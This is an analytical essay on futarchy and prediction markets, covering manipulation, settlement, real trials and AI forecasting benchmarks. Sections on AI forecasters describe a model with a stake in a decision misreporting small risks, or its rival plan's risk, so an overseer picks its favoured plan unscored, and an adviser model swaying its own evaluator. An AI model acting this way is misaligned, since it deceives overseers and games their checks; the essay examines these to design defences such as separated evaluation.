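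Hanson's national version of futarchy would not be fully automatic, since courts could strike out some proposals. His entry fee would deter frivolous proposals, but the reward he mentions for approved ones could encourage manipulation. A proposer who paid a $100,000 fee and received ten times that amount on approval would gain $900,000, even if the bill were worthless.

### When a single AI system makes the forecast

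If an overseer relies on one AI forecaster, nobody can profit by correcting a distorted forecast. Scoring the forecaster still gives it some incentive to report honestly. If it estimates a 50 percent chance of an event but reports 80 percent, its expected logarithmic score falls by 0.223 points. The same calculation gave the manipulator's $223 loss in the market when b was $1,000.

The score gives much less protection against false reports about small risks. Suppose the model's goal is to get the overseer to choose Plan A, whose true risk of data loss is 2 percent. If it reports 0.2 percent, its expected score falls by only 0.028 points. With a penalty of 3,000 points for data loss, the false report raises Plan A's apparent value from 40 to 94, which puts it ahead of Plan B at 54.

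The model could avoid even that penalty by leaving its forecast for Plan A unchanged and reporting a 2 percent risk for Plan B instead of 0.2 percent. Plan B's apparent value would fall to zero, so the overseer would choose Plan A and nobody would ever score the false forecast. The landowner's free bet against site A works the same way.

A model with a stake in the decision closely resembles the manipulators in Deck's experiment, who knew the truth and cared only about misleading the people who relied on the market. They succeeded with a third of the money, and a single model that supplies the whole forecast has even more control. The best forecasters protected themselves by looking at offers that came mostly from other traders. An overseer also needs independent information, which could come from a second model built by another developer or from employees rewarded for finding mistakes.

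Outsiders could also influence an AI forecaster without placing a bet. A company selling the software for Plan A might publish dozens of flattering reliability reports, hoping the model would read them. To distort a market price, the company would have to keep buying as other traders pushed the price back, but the reports could influence many forecasts at no further cost. A design like Bengio's, which records such reports as claims instead of facts, should reduce this problem if the model has some independent evidence of whether the claims are true.

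## Who decides how things turned out, and when?

A market can penalize a false forecast only if somebody later establishes what happened. The landowner who bid up site B expected to lose $47 only because the exchange would eventually compare her bets with the stadium's profits. Settlement is the step at which officials determine the outcome and the exchange pays the traders, so traders are really forecasting the number the officials will announce. If everybody expected a statistics agency to report a welfare index of 70 whatever the government did, the price would be 70 with or without any bill, and legislators would learn nothing from the markets.

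### Waiting twenty years to be paid

A bet on national welfare might take decades to settle. Money that earns 5 percent a year grows 2.65-fold in 20 years. If a bank charged a dollar for a pair of assets that would together pay a dollar in 20 years, hardly anyone would buy one, because the pair would be worth only about 38 cents today. A trader who paid 62 cents for an asset that she expected to pay 66 cents would gain 6.5 percent over the 20 years, compared with 165 percent if she left her money invested at 5 percent.

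Hanson's remedy is to have people bet with assets that earn a return, such as shares in a stock index fund or inflation-indexed government bonds. The trader then pays 0.62 of a fund share and receives 0.66 of a share if the index ends at 66. If a share costs $100 today and grows by 5 percent a year, her $62 becomes $175, compared with $165 if she had kept the shares.

She no longer loses by waiting, but her extra gain is still only about 0.3 percent a year. An analyst who could earn more by predicting next month's oil price would have little reason to study the bill. She could sell early if other traders came to agree with her, but then her profit would depend on what they believed, and somebody would still have to hold the asset to the end.

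Hanson concedes that long-term movements in overall market prices, such as stock market bubbles, may be an exception to the general efficiency of markets. Risk and delay most discourage speculators from correcting such errors, and would similarly discourage them from correcting a price for national welfare over several decades. He replies that no other institution does better, since neither academia nor the news media consistently predicted the over-investment of the dotcom years. That is a fair defence of markets against other institutions, but it gives little reason to trust a 4-cent gap between two 20-year forecasts.

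Fund shares can also distort the comparison between policies, because they are worth more when the country prospers. Suppose a cautious policy would certainly lead to an index of 61, while a risky one has an even chance of 70 or 50, for an average of 60. Fund shares will be worth $200 if the risky policy succeeds and $100 if it fails. A trader who cares only about expected dollars would pay (0.7 × 200 + 0.5 × 100) / (200 + 100), or 0.633 of a share, for the asset under the risky policy. The risky policy would then look about 2 points better when it is actually 1 point worse. Traders who valued an extra dollar more in bad times would offset some of this. Inflation-indexed bonds mostly avoid the problem, though they usually earn less than shares.

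### Bets on human extinction

Paying traders interest can't make them account for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Suppose a new law would bring the index to 62 if humanity survives but carries a 10 percent chance of extinction, while the status quo would bring it to 58 without that risk. Traders care only about futures in which the exchange pays them, so the prices are 62 and 58, and the law passes. If extinction counted as an index of zero, the expected index under the law would be 55.8, and the government would reject it.

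For disasters short of extinction, an analyst could correct the price. If money would be worth half as much after a war, traders would pay only half as much for a dollar received then, and the price would understate the chance of war. The analyst could work out the correction from other bets on what money would be worth after a war. This method fails for extinction because the payment would be worth nothing, so no correction could recover a forecast from the price.

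Ordinary prices might still reveal some of the danger. If everybody knew of a 10 percent chance of extinction on a certain date, contracts for fresh food delivered after that date should cost about 10 percent less than contracts for delivery before it. But a trader who noticed that prices did not reflect the danger could hardly profit from the error. She could only spend more of her money beforehand, so she would have little reason to correct the prices.

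Settling the bets early is more promising. The exchange could pay traders according to a trusted panel's estimate of the extinction risk, published five years after the law passed. In one version, anyone who claimed a grave risk would have to supply a plausible model, written as a short computer program that fitted the evidence so far. Opponents could answer with models in which the danger didn't arise. The market would then predict the conclusion of a slower and more careful process, much as a bet on a physics question might pay out according to a peer-reviewed paper.

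This gives traders a reason to predict the panel's judgment but no reason to improve on it. A trader who expected the panel to overlook a real danger would have to bet as if the danger didn't exist. Traders would also have a reason to bribe the panel.

### Who measures the result?

Hanson's plan to take the median of several independent agencies' figures protects against a single bribe. Suppose three agencies find an index of 59, 60 and 61. If a bribe persuaded the third to report 90, the average would rise to about 70, but the median would stay at 60. Bribing the first agency instead would raise the median only to 61. But the median gives no protection if all three agencies rely on the same faulty tax records, or if one minister appoints all their directors.

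An error in the welfare figure does little harm to the choice between policies if it is the same under each. If the agencies always added 3 points, the prices in the earlier example would be 65 and 61 instead of 62 and 58, and the gap would still be 4. The danger comes from errors that depend on the decision. Suppose a bill would lower the index from 58 to 56, but the ministers behind it would press the agencies to add 5 points if it passed. Traders who expected this would price welfare under the bill at 61, and the bill would become law without any dishonesty on their part.

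Hanson thinks such a scheme is unlikely. A plotter would have to commit to changing the figures if the decision went one way but not the other. He would also need a lot of money to bet, or would have to convince rich speculators of his plan without alerting the authorities. But traders can guess without being told that ministers want their own laws to look successful. It is more reassuring that much already depends on GDP figures, and that most rich countries, in Hanson's view, have kept corruption in the long-term figures tolerably low. Bills don't currently become law automatically on the basis of those figures, though, so futarchy would make falsifying them more tempting.

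Traders might also change the outcome itself. The closest case Hanson could find was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage firm PaineWebber. He spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the company's share price fell, then set off malicious code in 1,000 of its computers in 2002. The code did $3 million in damage, but the share price didn't fall and investigators soon caught him. Hanson concludes that few people can badly damage a company, that even fewer can badly damage a nation, and that anyone who could damage a nation can already profit from doing so through existing markets.

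The argument is weaker for the narrow markets that Hanson would use for small decisions. A stadium manager who had bet against the stadium could easily ruin a season. Bets on unlikely events are especially tempting to someone who can cause them. If an event is priced at 10 cents, she makes ten times her money, while someone who can prevent it pays 90 cents to receive a dollar. The exchange could require the first bettor to deposit another 80 cents, to be returned whatever happened. She would then only double her money, turning 90 cents into $1.80. But the deposit would achieve little, because a bank would readily lend her money that was certain to be returned.

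Watching the people who can affect the result may work better. Hanson gives the example of a market on dismissing a chief executive, and suggests requiring company insiders to trade under their own names.

### Keeping an adviser out of its own evaluation

Another AI model often judges how well an AI forecaster did, so the forecaster may be able to get a good result by persuading that model, without bribery or sabotage. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives the example of a company that asks outside providers for plans to move a computer system. A single language model could read their reports, choose a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and set the payments. A provider could then write a report that both wins the contract and persuades the model to judge the work a success.

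Della Penna proposes that a report should influence the decision but not the evaluation that determines its author's pay, a separation called settlement factorisation. In the example, it works as follows:

1. Software converts each report into a standard record of claims, forecasts and evidence.
2. The company chooses a provider, using all the records.
3. It evaluates the provider's work with evidence that the provider didn't write, such as hidden tests, system logs or a later audit.
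4. It publishes an explanation based on the recorded decision and evidence. The explanation has no effect on anybody's pay.

The separation will rarely be perfect. The evaluator might see part of the report, for instance, or be a copy of the model that wrote it and favour its own style. Della Penna works out how much of this a payment scheme can tolerate. Take the smallest amount by which an honest report would be expected to out-earn a dishonest one under a clean evaluation. Honesty remains the best choice if that amount is greater than D + 2Lε, where:

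- D is the most that the adviser could gain, apart from its pay, by changing the decision. Winning a contract is an example.
- L is the sensitivity of the payment to the evaluation. If payments range from 0 to 1, L is at most 1.
- ε is the leakage, the largest difference between the probability of any verdict under the actual evaluation and its probability under a clean one.

If D is 0.1, L is 1 and ε is 0.05, the threshold is 0.1 + 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.2. The leakage counts twice because the flawed evaluation might underpay an honest report by 0.05 and overpay a dishonest one by 0.05. Della Penna proves that both errors can reach full size at once, so a smaller multiple of the leakage would not always be safe.

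Suppose honesty is worth only 0.15, which is too little. If the company tripled all its payments, honesty would be worth 0.45, which is enough. The threshold would rise only to 0.4, because the leakage term would triple from 0.1 to 0.3 while the adviser's outside interest stayed at 0.1. If honesty were worth only 0.08, no increase would be enough, because the leakage term is already larger and would grow just as fast. Higher pay could even make manipulation more profitable.

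The company could instead use a clean evaluation in some cases, chosen at random. With honesty worth 0.15 and payments at their original level, it would have to do so more than half the time. The adviser must not be able to predict or influence which cases are chosen.

The company could estimate the leakage by rerunning the evaluator with a substitute for the adviser's report and everything else unchanged. If the evaluator declares success in 80 percent of runs with the adviser's report and 75 percent with the substitute, the leakage is at least 0.05 relative to an evaluation that uses the substitute. Della Penna proves that this comparison can be made with randomly drawn substitute reports for any such payment scheme, and that the resulting leakage is at most twice that of the best possible clean evaluation.

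Tests like this can't rule out a larger leakage, because some other report might sway the evaluator more. A guarantee has to come from the design. For example, the company could add enough randomness to the evaluator that no change in the report could raise the probability of any verdict by more than 5 percent. That would keep the leakage below 0.05, but it would also weaken the reward for honesty.

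Another of Della Penna's results concerns large groups. If a company pays its advisers according to whether the group's decision turns out to be right, each of them has little to lose by lying, because a single report hardly ever changes the decision. It could instead pay each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others who observed the same fact. If each adviser's clue is right two thirds of the time and payments vary by at most 1, honesty is worth the following amounts:

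| Advisers observing the same fact | Paid on the group's decision | Paid for agreeing with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 21 | at most 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 101 | at most 0.0002 | 0.33 |

Paying advisers for agreeing with each other may work less well in a small group, but it remains effective in a large one. However, it depends on the other advisers being honest, and advisers who arranged beforehand to give the same answer would be paid for doing so.

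Della Penna acknowledges that the separation doesn't prevent collusion of this kind, or stop one company from posing as several advisers who evaluate each other. The separation also doesn't make the clean evaluation correct or supply the incentive for honesty, which has to come from something like joint scoring. The broader claim that any robust advice scheme could be rebuilt in this form is still a conjecture. The paper proposes experiments but reports none, so it doesn't show how large the leakage is in real systems.

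### Paying by later forecasts

Some questions, such as how the country would have fared under a law that it rejected, will never have an outcome to check. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that settles on its own final forecast:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability.
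2. After each report, the market closes with a small, fixed chance.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the truth, and traders earn money if they moved the market closer to it.
4. The last k traders receive a flat fee instead.

Suppose a trader raises the forecast from 50 to 70 percent. If the market closes at 80 percent, her score is 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), a gain of 0.17. If it closes at 30 percent, she loses 0.26.

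The last trader has seen everyone else's forecast, so hers should be the best informed. An earlier trader could try to mislead her with a false report, but at least k people with their own information, including the last trader, will report afterward. The more of them there are, the less the false report affects the final forecast. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 62 later traders are enough to keep the expected effect below one percentage point if every trader's clue is right two thirds of the time, and 11 are enough if the clues are right 90 percent of the time. Because the market closes at random, no trader can know that her forecast will settle it.

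Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with a large enough k, no trader can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. Traders could also all repeat the same forecast, but they would earn nothing for accuracy, because nobody would have improved on the previous report.

The proof assumes a common prior, meaning that traders start with the same probabilities for everything relevant, know that they do, and differ only in the private information they receive afterwards. That private information must also be independent given the truth, so a rumour they all heard would not count as several pieces of evidence.

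Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, doubt that these assumptions hold in political disputes. They consider using such a market to judge whether one claim is relevant to another in a group's decision. Suppose half the traders believe tariffs generally help a country, half believe they hurt it, and both sides have seen the same evidence. If the last trader is likely to support tariffs, an opponent can earn more by predicting that trader's opinion than by reporting her own. They argue informally that the market is therefore not truthful in general, though it might be nearly so if the two sides started with similar beliefs.

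They also worry about traders who care which answer wins, and about markets where people can hide their identities. In such a market, one person could make all of the last k trades under different names, so those trades would no longer provide independent information.

Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. Within weeks, a market like theirs could settle a bet about welfare 20 years from now, which would solve the problem of delay. But if every trader made the same mistake about the economy, they would all be paid for repeating it, and they would lose no money if later statistics showed they were wrong.

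### When an AI system forecasts something nobody can see

Suppose an AI system forecasts a 1 percent chance that moving a company's records will leave a hidden security flaw. If no attack follows, the overseer still won't know whether there was a flaw. She could pay for a thorough inspection of a few moves, chosen at random after the forecasts are in, and score the system on those. She could also ask it for forecasts about copies of the computers in which her staff had planted flaws. Both methods test only for flaws that people know how to find or create, so a good score would be little evidence of how well the system forecasts kinds nobody has thought of.

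If the outcome is decades away, she can also ask for forecasts of earlier signs, such as what inspectors will find after one year and after five. Checking these would expose some bad forecasters early, although a system could predict the first five years well and still be wrong about the twentieth.

When inspection is impossible, the verdict of later, better-informed judges could stand in for the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues note that an organiser with enough trusted people can put them at the end of the market. An overseer could likewise have her own experts review the forecast using logs that the AI system never saw. Copies of the same system would not supply the independent evidence that the proof requires, because they share the same blind spots.

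As Della Penna advises for reviews of this kind, the system should not choose its reviewers, write the summary they read or set the criteria they use. The overseer should also tell the reviewers to record when they cannot judge a forecast, because a reviewer who has to give a verdict may adopt the system's account. She should not count those forecasts towards the system's record of accuracy. If a decision depends on one of them, she has good reason to prefer a plan she can reverse.

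## What happened when organisations tried futarchy?

The organisations that have tried parts of futarchy settled bets within days or months rather than decades, on things like a focus group's reaction or the price of a token. Their use of the market prices ranged from advice that managers could ignore to binding decisions about how an organisation spent its own money.

### Ford's markets on car features

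In 2010 Ford invited employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design to bet on possible features for its cars, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. In each market, they bet on whether a feature would reach a set level of interest in a focus group at a given price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed 48 of these markets, which drew 5,996 trades in 15 days. Ford's feature and sales markets together had 902 traders, who bet an artificial currency that earned them chances in a lottery for a few $100 gift certificates.

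Ford used the prices only as advice. Focus groups are small and expensive, so it combined their verdicts with the market's forecasts to get a less noisy estimate. In 2011 Ford announced that the trading had led it to drop the vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier.

High prices were roughly right, but prices below about 70 cents were much too high. Cowgill and Zitzewitz fitted a straight line to the trades, which showed that a feature priced at 80 cents paid about 77 cents on average, while one priced at 50 cents paid only about 26. Ford's ordinary markets on weekly car sales were more accurate, though they used the same software and some of the same traders. Their mean squared error was 25 percent lower than the Ford expert's, but with 78 forecasts the difference could be due to chance.

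The reason the feature markets did so badly is disputed. The error persisted after the hundredth trade, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of too little trading to move prices away from the 50 cents at which every market opened. Employees may have been too optimistic about Ford's ideas, or the records may be wrong. The 2013 working paper states that Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never cancelled a bet. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) corrected this in the published version after further discussions with Ford. Some features never reached customers, and Ford may have cancelled the bets on them instead of settling them at zero.

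Without that correction, accurate traders can look twice as optimistic as they should be. Suppose traders price a group of features at 40 cents, and 40 percent of them would succeed if tested. If Ford tests a random half and the records show zeros for the rest, the average payment appears to be 20 cents, half the price.

The critic who devised the bronze bull example offers another explanation in *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*. Traders may have reasoned that if managers tested a silly feature, they must know something in its favour. This decision selection bias would explain why someone who disliked the vacuum cleaner still paid 40 cents for it. But traders who allowed correctly for the managers' reasons would have been right about the features Ford tested, so the bias could account for the poor record only together with the false zeros. I don't think anyone can tell the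 explanations apart without a list of the features Ford tested.

After about two weeks, Ford began paying traders according to the final market price instead of the focus groups' reactions, so traders were only predicting what other traders would do. According to the critic, Ford switched because paying on the reactions would have revealed to too many employees which features it was testing and how customers had responded.

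Companies haven't always kept their markets open either, even when the markets gave better forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted markets that had forecast problems with a project. One of those projects later became a well-known failure. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that executives may prefer a vaguer measure of performance when they expect bad news, or may not want the news to spread among staff. *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) reports that Hanson responded to the published study by saying that the companies had discontinued their markets. A company that adopted a binding rule might well drop the rule the first time it went against a favourite project.

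### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains, let a market award grants in early 2025. Forecasters chose five of 22 projects to receive 100,000 of its OP tokens each. The Grants Council, the committee that normally awards such grants, chose five from the same list. Forecasters estimated how much each project's total value locked would rise on Optimism's blockchains over 84 days if it received a grant. Total value locked is the dollar value of the assets that people have deposited in a project's software.

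The organisations used play money, though Optimism promised prizes for accuracy. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten of the forecasters were new to Optimism's governance. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* corrects an error in settling the prizes, in which the ranking had treated a figure of 790 as 7.9.

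The market and the council agreed on two projects and disagreed on three:

| Project | Forecast rise | Market's rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
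| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

The market's five projects gained about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. The market's picks included the two best performers but also the worst. This is very little evidence. Even if the three projects that only the market picked had all beaten the three that only the council picked, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20.

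The forecasts were far too high. The five winners' forecasts added up to $239 million, but a commenter on Optimism's report put their actual gain at about $31 million. The errors were also uneven, so they could have changed the ranking. Rocket Pool, the market's favourite, gained nothing, and less than $4 million separated the forecasts for the fifth and tenth projects. Optimism suspects that forecasters exaggerated because they had no money to lose, and that some traded to win grants for particular projects.

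The measure also rose for reasons unrelated to the grants. If people have deposited 1,000 coins and the price of a coin goes from $2,000 to $3,000, the value locked rises by $1 million without any new deposits. A critic in the forum discussion of Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* argued that price changes accounted for most of the movement. Other programmes were also paying projects to attract deposits, and Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* acknowledges that this makes it hard to attribute growth to any one grant.

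I think the larger problem is that the ranking used only half of Hanson's rule. Forecasters estimated growth with a grant, but the contest did not subtract expected growth without one. Suppose one project would grow by $40 million with or without the money, and another would grow by $10 million with it and not at all without it. The contest would rank the first project higher, although only the second would grow because of the grant. In a follow-up, Optimism tried to estimate the grants' effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares projects just above a cut-off with those just below it, but with 22 projects, very few are close enough to the cut-off to compare.

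The contest also doesn't show how the market would have done against a council working with full applications. One participant in the council's vote complained that the council had received little more than a list of names, without plans for using the money, and said they had left some of their votes blank. They thought a random choice from the list would have been a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual, more thorough process.

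### Other markets for funding

Butter, the company that ran Optimism's markets, calls this design a conditional funding market. Projects compete for money, and the organiser funds those with the best forecasts on a chosen measure. Hajjar (2024) explains in *Futarchy, Today* that Butter preferred such a measure to a token's price because the price may reflect outside events or traders' guesses about each other. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, planned its own version. Optimism expected it to run without the limits of play money, and said Uniswap had already changed the forecasting question after seeing the first trial.

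Organisers tried a weaker version of futarchy on Filecoin, a data storage network. They ran two markets alongside a round of grants, one on which projects would be in the top 10 percent by funding and the other on which would be in the bottom 10 percent. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes this as a futarchy experiment and reports much more trading on the top projects. But the markets paid out according to how much money each project received, so even perfect forecasts would only have predicted the funders' own decisions. A trader who knew that the funders were about to back a useless project would have had to bet on it to make money.

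*AI Safety Research Futarchy*, which proposes using prediction markets to choose research projects for a programme called MARS, faces the same difficulty. The markets need a number for how well a project turned out, and the obvious measures, such as conference acceptance or reader ratings, reflect how other researchers received the work. A careful study that found nothing might score badly on both. The proposal is a sensible small-scale use of futarchy, since a programme can compare several projects and a poor choice wastes only a few months' work, but it isn't evidence that markets choose research well.

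### MetaDAO

MetaDAO, an online organisation on the Solana blockchain, goes furthest in basing its decisions on market prices. It governs itself by futarchy and provides the software for others to do so. It measures success by the price of the organisation's own token, which trades in the usual two conditional markets for each proposal. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a threshold of 3 percent between the two prices, averaged over time. If a proposal passes, people who bought in the adoption market own ordinary tokens, which they can sell the next day.

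This trading is in real money. Blockworks counted at least a dozen teams with proposals on the platform, and Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* reported that the first decision market at Sanctum, a financial start-up, drew more than 200 trades in three hours. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* shows rapid growth after that:

| | July to September 2025 | October to December 2025 |
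|---|---|---|
| Trading on proposals | $205,000 | $3.6 million |
| Organisations launched on MetaDAO under futarchy | 2 | 8 |
| Money raised in new token sales | $1.1 million | $18.7 million |

New software contributed to the growth. It temporarily moves some of the money in a token's ordinary market into its decision markets, which makes thin trading less of a problem.

In October 2025 the market approved MetaDAO's sale of up to two million of its own tokens, which brought in $10 million. By the end of the year MetaDAO's equity had risen from about $4 million to $16.5 million. The rise is weak evidence for the rule, because roughly four fifths of it is the $10 million itself, which MetaDAO got by giving buyers a share of the organisation. Whether the sale was wise depends on what MetaDAO does with the money and what price it could have got later. The token had also risen more than fivefold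 on news of the new trading software, so good results would have followed almost any decision made then.

The growth shows that investors will put real money into organisations governed this way and that the markets can handle a decision worth millions of dollars, but not that the decisions were better than a board's would have been. Pine Analytics reports trading, fees and fundraising, but not how many proposals traders rejected or how the approved ones turned out. It also warns that MetaDAO's income depends heavily on sentiment in the cryptocurrency market.

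Blockworks reports that all decisions go through the futarchy mechanism, but that three of six designated key holders can together remove or cancel a proposal. This is a sensible precaution given the attacks on token-based futarchy described earlier. It also means that a record without disasters might be partly due to the key holders, not only to the market.

### What success with a token price shows

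A token price avoids most of the settlement problems because the buyer receives the token, so nobody has to define welfare, appoint an agency or wait for statistics. But the price reflects what traders believe about the future. If they expect a pointless advertising campaign to excite other buyers, the token's price rises and the campaign passes. The critic of Ford's markets concedes that futarchy may suit cryptocurrency organisations because confidence makes up much of their tokens' value. That confidence would not help a legislature that wanted people to live longer, because lifespan doesn't depend on what traders believe.

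So MetaDAO's record provides little evidence about futarchy with a voted measure of welfare. It tests whether traders can predict what will please other traders, but not the separation of values from beliefs, because token holders never vote on what to value. A token price is also useless for small decisions. As Blockworks points out, traders wouldn't expect a new mascot to move it. The closest parallel in Hanson's work is his pair of markets on dismissing a chief executive, though shares are usually backed by profits.

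### The study of decentralised science

Another way to judge futarchy is to ask how it would have decided questions that an organisation settled by vote. Weidener and Shilina attempted this in *Futarchy in decentralized science* (*Frontiers in Blockchain*, 2025) for online organisations that fund scientific research and let token holders vote on proposals. Their paper contains observations and a simulation, and the observations are much stronger.

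Weidener and Shilina collected voting records from 13 organisations between January 2024 and April 2025. VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing, rejected seven of its 26 proposals, and 19 of the 26 drew votes against. AthenaDAO passed all 12 of its proposals, one with votes from only six of its roughly 470 token holders. Most of the organisations with a reported rate considered one proposal a month or fewer. Weidener and Shilina conclude that few of these organisations are ready for futarchy, which needs frequent decisions and people who disagree. That seems right, since a group that can find only six voters would probably struggle to find enough traders.

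Weidener and Shilina also noticed how much happens before the formal vote. When VitaDAO considered funding a company called Fission Pharma, 18 of the 20 people in an early forum poll agreed, but the proposal later passed with only 51.6 percent. They worry that such polls could influence traders before a market opens. They recommend setting the measure before trading starts and restarting the market if anyone changes it.

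The simulation covered ten VitaDAO proposals and involved no traders or prices. Weidener and Shilina took the documented result of each proposal and compared it with their own estimate of what would have happened if it had failed. Futarchy was then assumed to choose whichever value was higher. They give four examples:

| Proposal | Value if passed | Estimated value if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 10 percent more tokens to raise money | $4 million | $0.5 million |
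| Fund Fission Pharma | 1 (company launched) | 0 |
| Formalise the election of stewards | 0.8 on an index | 0.3 |
| Fund HDAX Therapeutics | $3.2 million and milestones | 0 |

Futarchy's supposed choice matched the vote in all ten cases, but the method almost guaranteed this. It required a documented result, which favours proposals that led to something, and compared that result with an estimate for rejection that was low or zero. The researchers take part in this community and already knew how the votes had gone. They report that changing the estimates for rejection by 20 percent made no difference, but a change of that size has no effect on an estimate of zero and leaves $0.6 million far below $4 million.

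Real traders would also have had to forecast these results before anyone knew them, which is the hard part. Weidener and Shilina acknowledge most of these limits and call the agreement descriptive. I give that agreement no weight as evidence that markets would have chosen well.

### The comparison that is usually missing

Judging any of these trials requires knowing what the organisation would have chosen without the market and how that choice would have turned out. Ford published no list of the features it would otherwise have built. MetaDAO has no parallel board recording its own decisions. The decentralised science study used the organisation's actual choices, but the outcomes of the alternatives were invented. Optimism came closest to providing this information, because the council recorded its choices and both its picks and the market's received money.

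Repeating Optimism's design with a better measure would be worthwhile, but it would take a long time. If the market's pick did better than the council's in 60 percent of disagreements, an organisation would need nearly 200 disagreements, compared with Optimism's three, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. An organisation that can carry out only one of the two choices could toss a coin to decide whose to follow and compare the average results, but this would usually take even longer.

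A company testing an AI forecaster could collect this evidence much faster. For each routine change to its computers, staff could write down which plan they would choose before seeing the forecasts. Whenever the forecasts favoured a different plan, they could try both on copies of the machines. At ten disagreements a day, the company would have 200 comparisons within a month. The results would apply only to routine changes, though, and a forecaster that beat the staff on those might still be worse than they are at judging a rare and dangerous change.

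## Can AI forecasters take the place of the market?

The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. To replace futarchy's market, they would also have to forecast what a policy would change and gather information scattered among many people. The evidence that they can do either is much weaker.

### Forecasting events

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. In August the system scored 76.6 on those questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Epoch AI explains that 100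 on this scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. FRI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi's system or the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024. FRI adjusts for this statistically but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving while the human score has stayed the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is fair.

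Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving bots and professional forecasters the same new questions. In early 2026, ten professionals and a team of leading bots answered 99 of them. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37, where zero means equal accuracy. A year earlier it had been −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

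Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions settle within four months, while a bet on national welfare could take decades to settle.

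There is a further difficulty in using ForecastBench to argue for replacing markets. On market questions, it shows entrants the market's own price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. FRI also runs its own basic models, which have no research tools, with and without the price:

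| Forecast | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |

These models did little better than guessing without the market price, which wouldn't exist if a forecaster replaced the market. Stronger systems may depend on the price less, but their developers don't publish what information those systems use.

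AI systems also do well on ForecastBench's other questions, which concern statistics such as economic series and share prices. By July, 17 entries placed above the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking for these questions. Past figures are a good guide to most of these statistics, but none exist for a new law.

### Forecasting what an action would change

A forecaster can have an excellent record of predicting events and still be unable to predict the effects of policies. Suppose the state of the economy moves a welfare index up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, while each bill adds or subtracts one point. A forecaster that predicted the economy's effect perfectly, but could not tell which bills were good, would remove 99 percent of the squared error in forecasts of the index and still do no better than a coin toss at deciding whether to pass a bill.

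Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, found something similar in medicine. The test used 878 comparisons from 655 clinical trials. AI systems forecast the difference in results between the treated patients and a comparison group, once from the full trial plan and once with the treatment's name and description removed. The table shows how much of the squared error each system removed, compared with always predicting the average effect:

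| System | Treatment shown | Treatment hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Program trained on past trials | 21% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 46% |

Most of the accuracy came from features of the trial other than the treatment, such as the disease and the way doctors measured success. The program trained on past trials even made better forecasts when the treatment was hidden. For Claude, knowing the treatment reduced the error from 54 to 43 percent of the baseline, a reduction of about a fifth. This matters for a decision rule because two policies for the same country share the same background, so only the part of the forecast that depends on the policy can distinguish them.

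A fifth is probably an underestimate, since a trial's other details often reveal the treatment. A language model could name the class of the hidden drug 45 percent of the time, against 2 percent by chance. Claude also used the information sensibly, since its forecast changed sign in 86 percent of cases when Koyun swapped the two groups.

But Claude may have been trained on some of the results. Koyun could rule this out only for Llama, in 217 comparisons from trials that ended after Llama's training data did. In those comparisons, information about the treatment reduced the remaining error by 1 percent, with an interval from −10 to 12 percent. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether Llama's small advantage elsewhere came from memory.

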